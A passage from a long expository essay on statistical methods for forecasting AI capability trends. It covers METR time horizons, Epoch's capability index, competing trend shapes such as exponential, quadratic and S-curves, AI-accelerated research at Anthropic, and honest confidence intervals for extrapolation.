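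An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend, and the change is larger when the data cover a narrower range of lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the recorded lengths were right for the shortest tasks and gradually became twice too long for the longest, the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the estimate. The error would be larger for a forecaster who used only recent systems, whose measured horizons rose from 1 to 12 hours, if the 12-hour figure should be 6. The systems would then have gained 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6, and an estimated doubling time of four months should be five and a half.

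This is a realistic concern, because most of the longest tasks have no measured human times. The METR statistician in the discussion of Moss's post said that roughly five of the longest 30 do. In his January note, Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with observing that a systematic error in the lengths assigned to these tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the estimates would understate the growth of the horizons. The published data were not enough to test this.

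The success threshold can also change the slope of the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's human participants, so the horizon is the task length at which the human and AI success curves cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in one moves the crossing point a long way, so this measure is especially sensitive to errors in either curve.

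### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

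Here p is the probability of success, α is the AI system's ability, and f is the spline, which never decreases. All systems share the same f and β because no single system has enough results to determine a flexible curve. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each system, but these splines did not beat the simpler fits.

A second version gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on the task's length and family. It also allows repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results. Under the standard approach, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures if attempts were independent, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

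Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four of them, and scored its predictions on the fifth, using 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Both versions of their model beat the logistic curve with shared steepness on every reported measure, and that curve beat METR's standard curve on all but one. The gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero for most individual AI systems, so the evidence for it comes from pooling them.

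The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. In that range, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for an AI system, so a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates change most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

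For the strongest systems, the old and new success curves are nearly the same, so the flat region has little effect on the current starting point of a forecast. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They find that their ability estimates α, rescaled to fit METR's chart, match METR's horizons with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's straight-line assumption may therefore produce a good measure of general ability on the suite, even where it gives the wrong task length.

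Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the present tasks. With steady gains in ability, horizons would surge if f flattened again at several days and grow more slowly if it steepened. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports that AI systems remain weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding. Human time may predict difficulty less well when the suite mixes such different kinds of work.

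### Epoch's capability index

Most benchmarks have no human completion times. Epoch AI instead combines ordinary benchmark scores into one index, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. For each AI system and benchmark, they assume

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. They fitted all these quantities together to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Overlapping results link the benchmarks, so the index can compare an old system with a new one that never took the same test.

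The data don't determine the capability scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best systems gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend for three years gives about 4.4 units in October 2028.

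To interpret this number, Ho and colleagues related the index to METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Ho and colleagues used the relation, which had an R-squared of 0.85, to convert their forecast for October 2028 to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty in the yearly gain alone would produce nearly the same ratio, since e^(3.69 × 3 × 0.22) is 11.4. The interval therefore seems to leave out both the scatter in the conversion and uncertainty about whether the trend will stay straight. They call the extrapolation naive and warn that slower growth in computing power or AI-assisted research could change the trend.

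Few systems do well on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty of these benchmarks is hard to estimate, and the index's estimates are probably too high. The index also gives each system a single score, which doesn't show where the system is specialised. Claude systems, for example, do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

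Epoch's index rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's horizons rise exponentially. The two describe a similar trend, because under the conversion formula, adding a fixed amount to the index multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Some critics argue that neither measure shows how fast capability is growing. Nobody has shown that one unit of the index, or one doubling of the horizon, is always the same amount of capability, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature.

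The size of a step on the index depends on the assumed curve. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, a logistic curve makes the steps from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88% and 88% to 95% one unit each. The thicker-tailed Cauchy curve, one of Barry's alternatives, would make them about 0.9, 1.7 and 4.1 units. Combining many benchmarks constrains the spacing only if their curves all have the same shape. Benchmark designers also choose questions that separate current systems, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress.

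A time horizon has a natural unit and a true zero, but the critics' objection still applies. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12, is larger than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it is the same size as a step from 5 minutes to 12. The data can't show which measure better reflects capability. People may also need exponentially more time as tasks get harder, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in horizons. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found is direct evidence that equal multiples of the horizon can require unequal gains in ability.

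The criticism is persuasive against claims that AI systems have become "twice as capable", or that capability in general is accelerating. It is less persuasive against a forecast of something observable, such as the date when an AI system will complete half of the 40-hour tasks in a specified suite, because that forecast can be right or wrong whatever a doubling means. However, the forecaster still has to choose a scale for the trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

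## Choosing the shape of the trend over time

A straight line through the logarithms of METR's time horizons implies that the doubling time is constant. Yet estimates of the doubling time have fallen, from about seven months in the 2025 paper to about four in early 2026. Forecasters disagree about whether growth sped up once, is still speeding up, or will soon slow down. All three kinds of curve fit the existing data fairly well, but the dates they predict for reaching a given time horizon can be years apart.

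### Doubling times since 2019

The published estimates cover different periods and tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave separate figures for 2024 and 2025 on METR's original tasks. METR's newer figures, in *METR Time Horizons*, come from the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and Moss reanalysed that suite's results.

| Estimate | AI systems covered | Task suite | Doubling time |
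|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | Original | 185 days (6.1 months) |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | Original | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| METR, early 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | About 4 months |
| METR, early 2026 | 2025 only | Time Horizon 1.1 | About 3 months |
| Moss | Systems with Time Horizon 1.1 results | Time Horizon 1.1 | 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) |

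The differences matter even for a target as near as a one-month horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of a working month. The trend would reach one month in spring 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, in May 2027 with a four-month doubling time, and in January 2027 with a three-month doubling time.

The new task suite can't explain the whole decline, because Greenblatt's figures show a decline within the original suite. The evidence for any single year comes from only a few systems, though. The speed-up is also less clear at 80% success. A commenter on the *METR Time Horizons* post argued that 80% horizons stalled after GPT-4, rose quickly for a while, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. Measurement error in the recent 50% horizons could account for some of the difference between the 50% and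 80% trends.

### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss combined METR's two stages into one statistical model. Each AI system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that tends to rise with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Moss tried four curves for how ability changes over time. For each curve, the table gives the average dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. Moss mentions 125 years as a possible threshold for the fully automated coder in forecasts by the group AI Futures.

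| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | Depends on the fitted exponent | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
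| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a statistical model assigns to each observation after being fitted to all the others. The four total scores differ by at most about 6 points, and Moss concludes that the data are insufficient to distinguish the curves. The observations left out come from the same years as the rest, so the score measures how well a curve describes the past and hardly tests how well it extrapolates.

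For the one-month horizon, switching from the linear to the quadratic trend moves the average date by 10 months, less than the 14-month width of the linear trend's interval. For the 125-year horizon, the switch moves the date by 31 months, more than the interval's 28-month width, and the quadratic trend's average date falls a year and a half before the linear trend's interval begins. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

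The shape of the trend also determines how much other disputes matter. Using the marginal instead of the typical definition of 80% success delays the 125-year date by 20 months under the linear trend but by 10 months under the quadratic trend, because a faster-growing curve makes up the difference sooner.

Some of Moss's results do favour acceleration. Moss fitted a power law that allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential, and the estimated exponent implied faster growth. However, Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the estimated date hardly moved from the prior. The data therefore contain almost no information about whether or when that would happen.

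Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more sharply curved trends would probably fit those early years badly. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores differed by at most about 3 points. Adding the early systems also introduced a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. No single smooth curve follows that kink well, so Moss prefers to leave the early systems out.

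Whether to include the early systems depends on what produced the kink. If the trend has been bending gradually since 2019, those systems are the best evidence of how fast it bends, but if the underlying process changed in 2024, they reflect a process that no longer operates.

An invented example shows how long a quadratic trend can look like a single change in growth rate. Suppose horizons grew by 1.7 doublings a year from the start of 2019 to the start of 2024, and by 3 a year afterwards. The quadratic that best fits 2019 through 2025 stays within 0.55 doublings of this broken line throughout that period. If the new rate then continues, the quadratic's forecast is almost exactly right for the start of 2029, but it is 2.6 times the actual horizon at the start of 2031 and 37 times at the start of 2034.

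### Reasoning training as a structural break

A structural break is a change in the process behind a trend, after which a curve fitted to the earlier data no longer applies. The obvious candidate for a break in AI capabilities is the arrival of reasoning systems, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this explanation against seven others. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to data from 2023 onwards, including a single straight line, a quadratic, an exponential and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored its predictions for the following six months, added one observation, and repeated the process. It did this for four measures:

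| Measure | Best-performing description |
|---|---|
| Epoch's capability index | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% horizon | Separate lines |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Separate lines |
| An index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning systems started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning systems. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts per problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

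This is good evidence that progress sped up on code and mathematics, but weaker evidence that the trend changed abruptly. Epoch AI tested the ranking by removing observations, one at a time or in blocks, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. Several accelerating curves did well enough that Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. Six months is also too short to distinguish curves that diverge only after several years, like the two in the invented example.

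The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI knew when reasoning systems had appeared, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to put a break there. The break also has more than one cause, since developers began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training reinforces its successes. These methods work best where software can check the result, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

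### The dispute over AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of the two forecasting methods extended METR's trend and gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

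Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, fifteen doublings take 32 months instead of the 60 they would take at a constant rate, and thirty take 38 months instead of 120. The horizon becomes infinite at month 40. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, fifteen doublings take 43 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a percentage that a few years of noisy horizon measurements can't determine.

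In a June 2025 critique, the blogger titotal argued that many different curves fit the past horizons, so the data did not justify putting so much weight on this one. In a later exchange, titotal calculated that, with the model's median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of human work in about five weeks, while computing power, training data and staff barely changed. The model accounted separately for AI speeding up research, so titotal suspected that it counted some of this acceleration twice.

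The forecasters agreed that many curves fit and that their reasoning about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but they decided they should have given such growth more weight. Their main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible with finite computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argue that very long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that can manage a 1,000-year task should need little further improvement to manage a 2,000-year one.

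The argument from infinity supports an eventual upward bend in the trend, but not one that starts now. Horizons could grow exponentially for years, and the trend could bend only once they reach months or decades. The argument about shared skills is more useful for timing the bend because it implies that doublings get easier as tasks get longer, which researchers could test with longer tasks. So far there is no sign of this for tasks longer than 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly steady rise in difficulty.

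The critique also exposed mistakes in the model, which had reproduced past progress badly, mostly because of a bug. After the forecasters fixed it, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better and the exponential version matched them worse. They called this luck, since they had not run the check before publishing. Under one forecaster's settings, corrections and other improvements moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the direct mistakes that titotal had found accounted for nine of the 27 months.

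### The S-curve and squared error in hours

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the shape, and their result depends on the scale on which they measured error. Their S-curve is

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. They compared it with METR's exponential and with three versions of a more complex model, using the average squared error in the horizon. The last column takes the square root, which gives the typical miss.

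| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Complex model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Complex model with splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Complex model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair. The single S-curve is fitted to minimise the error in the table, but METR's line is fitted to minimise squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% miss is 36 minutes on a three-hour horizon and 0.4 seconds on a two-second one. Squared error in minutes gives the first miss about 29 million times as much weight as the second, while squared error in logarithms gives them equal weight.

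A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes follows the last few systems. Plotted in minutes, their horizons rose roughly in a straight line, from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to just under three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so it fits these points well.

The paper gives the ceiling only as a symbol, but the midpoint of 6 June 2025 and those two systems are enough to estimate it. An S-curve through both points has a ceiling of about 3.6 hours. It also puts GPT-2's horizon at about a ten-thousandth of a second, whereas METR measured 2 seconds. That error is negligible in minutes but amounts to more than 14 doublings on a logarithmic scale.

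The logarithmic scale suits these data better because uncertainty about a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. Its drawback is that GPT-2 gets as much weight as the newest system, although GPT-2 may have little bearing on what happens next.

Later measurements soon passed the 3.6-hour ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, a result METR published before the paper came out in February 2026. On the newer suite, GPT-5.2 reached about 6.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12. The newer suite gives somewhat higher readings, but Barry's lowest doubly corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is still 5.2 hours, well above the ceiling.

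The more complex model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each technology follows its own S-curve over time, and the reasoning term applies only to systems that use reasoning. The fitted curve for the base technology passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

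Ge and colleagues also prove a result about a simplified version, in which k S-curves, one for each technology, have evenly spaced midpoints and multiply together. Each curve grows almost exponentially before its midpoint and contributes little growth after it. The growth rate of the product is therefore proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet matured. With three technologies, it falls in steps from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. On this view, someone who extrapolates an exponential assumes that new breakthroughs will keep replacing old ones.

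This is a plausible account of how a long exponential could end, but the simplified version can only slow down, whereas the measured doubling time got shorter. The fitted version can speed up when reasoning is introduced. Its predicted plateau has not appeared so far. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

### Compute limits and the timing of a plateau

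The exponential trend in horizons has lasted almost eight years. It may well end eventually, but this alone is a poor reason to expect it to end soon. A forecaster who knew only the trend's age, and treated the present as equally likely to be any point in its lifetime, would put the chance of it ending within the next r years at r/(8 + r), which is 11% for one year and 50% for eight.

A forecaster who expects an earlier plateau needs specific evidence, and the best candidate is the supply of computing power. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. If this training uses 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can increase it tenfold and use only 9% more compute in total. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much total compute. The post therefore forecast that the doubling time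 would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

Total compute faces a longer-term limit. The post estimates that it has grown by a factor of three to four each year, and that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If progress depends mainly on compute, a trend fitted to the years of rapid spending will be too steep once compute growth slows. However, horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, much faster than compute, which somewhat weakens the case that progress depends mainly on compute.

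Even if growth returned completely to the old rate, horizons would stay above the old trend line. Two years of 3.5-month doublings produce horizons about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings, a gap that would take another two years to cover at the old rate. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore start the slower line from the current level instead of going back to the line fitted to 2019–2025.

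### AI systems that speed up AI research

The main reason to expect a break in the other direction is that AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. METR staff studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's systems have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It considers the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

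The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. The estimate depends on which systems and which shape the analyst chooses:

| Analysis of the index | New rate compared with the old rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's fit to systems from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump followed by a steeper line | 1.63 times |

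The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of informal notes that redraw METR's chart. Dprkay suspected that Anthropic's larger Mythos systems had produced a one-off jump, followed by a more moderate acceleration, and found that this matched the data quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one could argue from public systems alone for a jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, but thinks the unreleased systems in METR's data rule this out.

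The difference matters for a forecast because a jump does not repeat. On METR's line, the index now rises by about 29 points a year. If the true rate is 1.63 times the old one instead of 1.9 times, the index rises by about 25 points a year. Starting from the same level, the two forecasts are about 12 points apart after three years, which equals nearly ten months of progress at the old rate.

METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's systems are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October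 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported steady progress in October 2026. The two findings are compatible because they cover different companies and use different measures. Together with the figure of 1.4 across all developers, they suggest that forecasters should not apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

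Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI systems do in real research. Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons. Naam finds that, at 80% success, these converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would delay a forecast by 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. However, four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and company work is messier than the tasks behind the converted horizons.

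If AI is the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, a constant faster rate may also be the wrong shape. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates what it would take to double the rate of capability progress, which depends on training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute is fixed, doubling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times the labour, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

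If AI systems speed up AI research, the research would produce better systems that speed it up further, and the trend would bend upwards. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. But the loop could weaken, because experiments still need compute and each new idea takes more labour than the last. METR's data have one rate of progress before October 2025 and a faster one after it, which shows that Anthropic's progress sped up but not that it will keep speeding up.

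## Forecasting with fewer assumptions about shape

A forecaster who can't justify a straight line, a quadratic or an S-curve can use nonparametric methods, which estimate the curve from the data without choosing a formula in advance. These methods work well between observed points. Past the last point, they still need a rule for continuing the curve, and that rule is often a software default. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) explain in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that assuming smoothness is enough to estimate a curve within the range of the data, but extrapolation requires a further assumption.

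### What flexible methods do after the last data point

Local regression estimates the curve's height at a date by fitting a line to nearby points only. The bandwidth sets how far away a point can be and still be included. A simpler version averages the nearby points instead. No points lie near a date four years in the future, so either version must use the most recent ones. The fitted line continues their slope, while the average stays at their level.

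A spline, the kind of curve Nguyen and Fithian used for task difficulty, is made of polynomials joined end to end, and the last polynomial continues past the end of the data. If that polynomial is a cubic, small errors grow quickly. An error of 0.05 in the coefficient of u³, where u is years since the last system, moves the curve by at most 0.05 doublings over the final year of data, but by 3.2 doublings four years after the last system. A "natural" cubic spline avoids this by becoming a straight line at the edge of the data.

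A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. The forecaster supplies a prior mean, which is the curve expected before seeing any data, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the curve's heights at two dates. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(t, t′) = s² × exp(−(t − t′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the typical distance between the curve and the prior mean, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the influence of a data point fades. The kernel is stationary, which means that it depends only on the gap between the dates. After one exact observation y₀, with a constant prior mean m, the forecast for d years later is

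m + ρ × (y₀ − m), where ρ = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

and its standard deviation is s × √(1 − ρ²). The forecast keeps 61% of the observation's distance from the mean after one length-scale, 14% after two and 1% after three. With more observations it takes a different path to the same place. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023) argues that every regular stationary kernel behaves this way. The uncertainty also returns to its prior width, as *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021) notes, so the interval stops widening however far ahead the forecast goes.

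The table shows the result of applying these rules to the invented trend from earlier, y = t + 0.1t² doublings above one minute. Each method is assumed to have recovered the curve perfectly over years 0 to 4. The Gaussian process has a length-scale of one year, and its prior mean is the average of the data.

| Method | After year 4 | Horizon at year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, stationary kernel | Returns to the prior mean | 6 minutes |
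| Local average | Stays at the last level | 49 minutes |
| Local line or natural spline | Continues the last slope | 119 hours |
| Ordinary cubic spline | Continues the last polynomial | 360 hours |

The true value is 360 hours. The cubic spline matches this only because the invented curve is a polynomial and the values in the table include no scatter.

A forecaster can improve the Gaussian process by changing the prior. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) calls a non-zero mean function or a non-local kernel essential for robust extrapolation in an example of this kind. If the prior mean is a straight line, however, the forecast returns to that line, so the forecaster is again assuming a linear trend. In *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, Wilson and Adams (2013) designed kernels that continue patterns in the data and tested them on atmospheric carbon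 dioxide and airline passenger numbers. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) instead estimates the prior mean and kernel from a collection of past series. For AI capabilities, those series might be the histories of other technologies, and the quality of the forecast would depend on how closely AI progress resembles them.

### Bounding the change in slope

The forecaster can also state the assumption about the future as a number. Suppose the slope of the trend changes by at most M per year. Then u years after the last data point, the slope is within Mu of its current value. Adding up these differences over h years shows that a forecast which continues the current level and slope is wrong by at most

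Mh²/2

With M equal to 0.2 doublings per year squared, the error is at most 0.4 doublings after two years, 1.6 doublings (a factor of 3) after four years, and 6.4 doublings (a factor of 84) after eight years.

The invented curve bends at exactly this rate. At year 4 it has reached 5.6 doublings and is rising by 1.8 a year, so the forecast for year 8 is 12.8 doublings, with a range of 11.2 to 14.4. The true value is 14.4, the upper end of the range.

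Pfister and Bühlmann instead take the limits from past data, assuming that a chosen derivative of the curve stays within its observed range. On the invented curve, the slope ran from 1.0 to 1.8 doublings a year over years 0 to 4. If it stays in that range, the value at year 8 is between 9.6 and 12.8, which excludes the true value. If the forecaster applies the assumption to the rate at which the slope changes, the forecast is exactly 14.4, because that rate was constant. Both versions fit the data up to year 4 perfectly, so the forecaster can't use those data to choose between them.

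METR's time horizons show how much the choice of M matters in practice. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four over two years, the slope rose from about 1.7 to 3 doublings a year, or by roughly 0.65 a year. With that as M and the slope of 3 treated as exact, a forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 reaches a one-month horizon between March and August 2027. A 125-year horizon could arrive as early as mid-2029 or never, because the slowest permitted path stops growing after 4.6 years, at less than nine working months. Allowing the slope to change this fast therefore hardly affects the nearer forecast but makes the distant one almost useless. If the slope instead jumped all at once when reasoning systems arrived, no finite M holds even for the past data.

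### Honest intervals

The bound Mh²/2 applies when the current level and slope are known, but the forecaster has to estimate them. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, show how to combine the error from estimation with the error from curvature. They call an interval honest if it contains the true value at the stated rate for every curve that obeys the bound.

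To construct the interval, the forecaster divides the largest bias the estimate could have under the bound by the standard error to get a ratio b. The interval extends on either side of the estimate by the standard error times the 95th percentile of |Z + b|, where Z is a standard normal variable. This multiplier is the usual 1.96 when b is 0, 2.18 when b is 0.5, and about b + 1.645 when b is large. The interval is shorter than one that adds the whole of this largest bias to the usual margin, because an estimate can't be biased upwards and downwards at once.

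Armstrong and Kolesár recommend 2.18 for a common case, a local line at a date within the data or at its edge. There the analyst can limit the bias by using only very close points. A forecast for year 8 is at least four years from any data, so its bias is much larger. For the 15 invented systems, with a known scatter of 0.3 and M at 0.2, straight-line fits give these results in doublings:

| Systems used | Worst-case bias | Standard error | Honest 95% interval |
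|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 3.5 | 0.38 | ±4.1 |
| Last 10 | 2.7 | 0.62 | ±3.7 |
| Last 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | ±4.6 |

Dropping the oldest systems helps at first because it reduces the bias, but with only five systems the slope becomes too imprecise. The best of these intervals is still about four times as wide as the ±0.95 from ordinary regression. With 150 systems, that interval would shrink to about ±2.9, and with unlimited data to ±1.6, which is Mh²/2.

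The remaining ±1.6 is what Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, call "identification uncertainty", meaning that we might not know how to extrapolate the past trend even if we knew it exactly. They study policy evaluations that compare an affected group with an unaffected one. If the two groups were already drifting apart before the policy, economists have to guess how the gap would have changed without it. Economists commonly extend the gap in a straight line. Rambachan and Roth relax this assumption by letting the slope change by up to M between consecutive periods, so M = 0 gives the straight line. With yearly periods the slope can change immediately, so the largest error after four years is 10M, compared with 8M from the continuous formula.

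They also offer a version in which the largest future change in slope is a chosen multiple of the largest past one. For both versions, they recommend reporting results for several values of the bound. A capability forecaster could do the same and report the value at which a conclusion fails. For example, ignoring estimation error, the claim that the invented trend will pass 10 doublings by year 8 holds if M is below 0.35. Readers can then judge whether a sharper bend is plausible.

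Armstrong and Kolesár cite proofs that no method can estimate the bound M from the data and still guarantee coverage for every curve in the class, unless the analyst adds further restrictions. Methods that seem to avoid a choice of M rely on an implicit one. The proofs concern curves within the range of the data. Forecasting is even harder, because no measurement before year 4 limits how sharply the trend can bend afterward. Armstrong and Kolesár advise using knowledge of the problem to choose M and trying a range of values. For AI capabilities, that knowledge might include how fast developers can add computing power.

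*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) relies more on the past trend. It suggests that if R-squared and visual inspection support a simple polynomial trend, a researcher can extend the polynomial and report a single estimate without widening the bounds. This test seems too weak for capability trends. The straight line fitted to the invented curve also had a high R-squared, but its forecast for year 8 was far too low.

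However, an honest interval can't reliably exclude some false values. Freeman (2026) studies the range of these values, called the "dead zone", in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*. The dead zone extends to twice the bias bound on either side of the truth. In the invented example, the interval from unlimited data runs from 11.2 to 14.4, so if the true value is 14.4, the interval still includes a value 3.2 doublings too low, a factor of 9. Freeman proves that the dead zone results from requiring honesty, so no better procedure can avoid it. A forecaster who picks a very cautious M will therefore get a safe interval, but it may be too wide to help a decision-maker much.

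### Networks that learn from example curves

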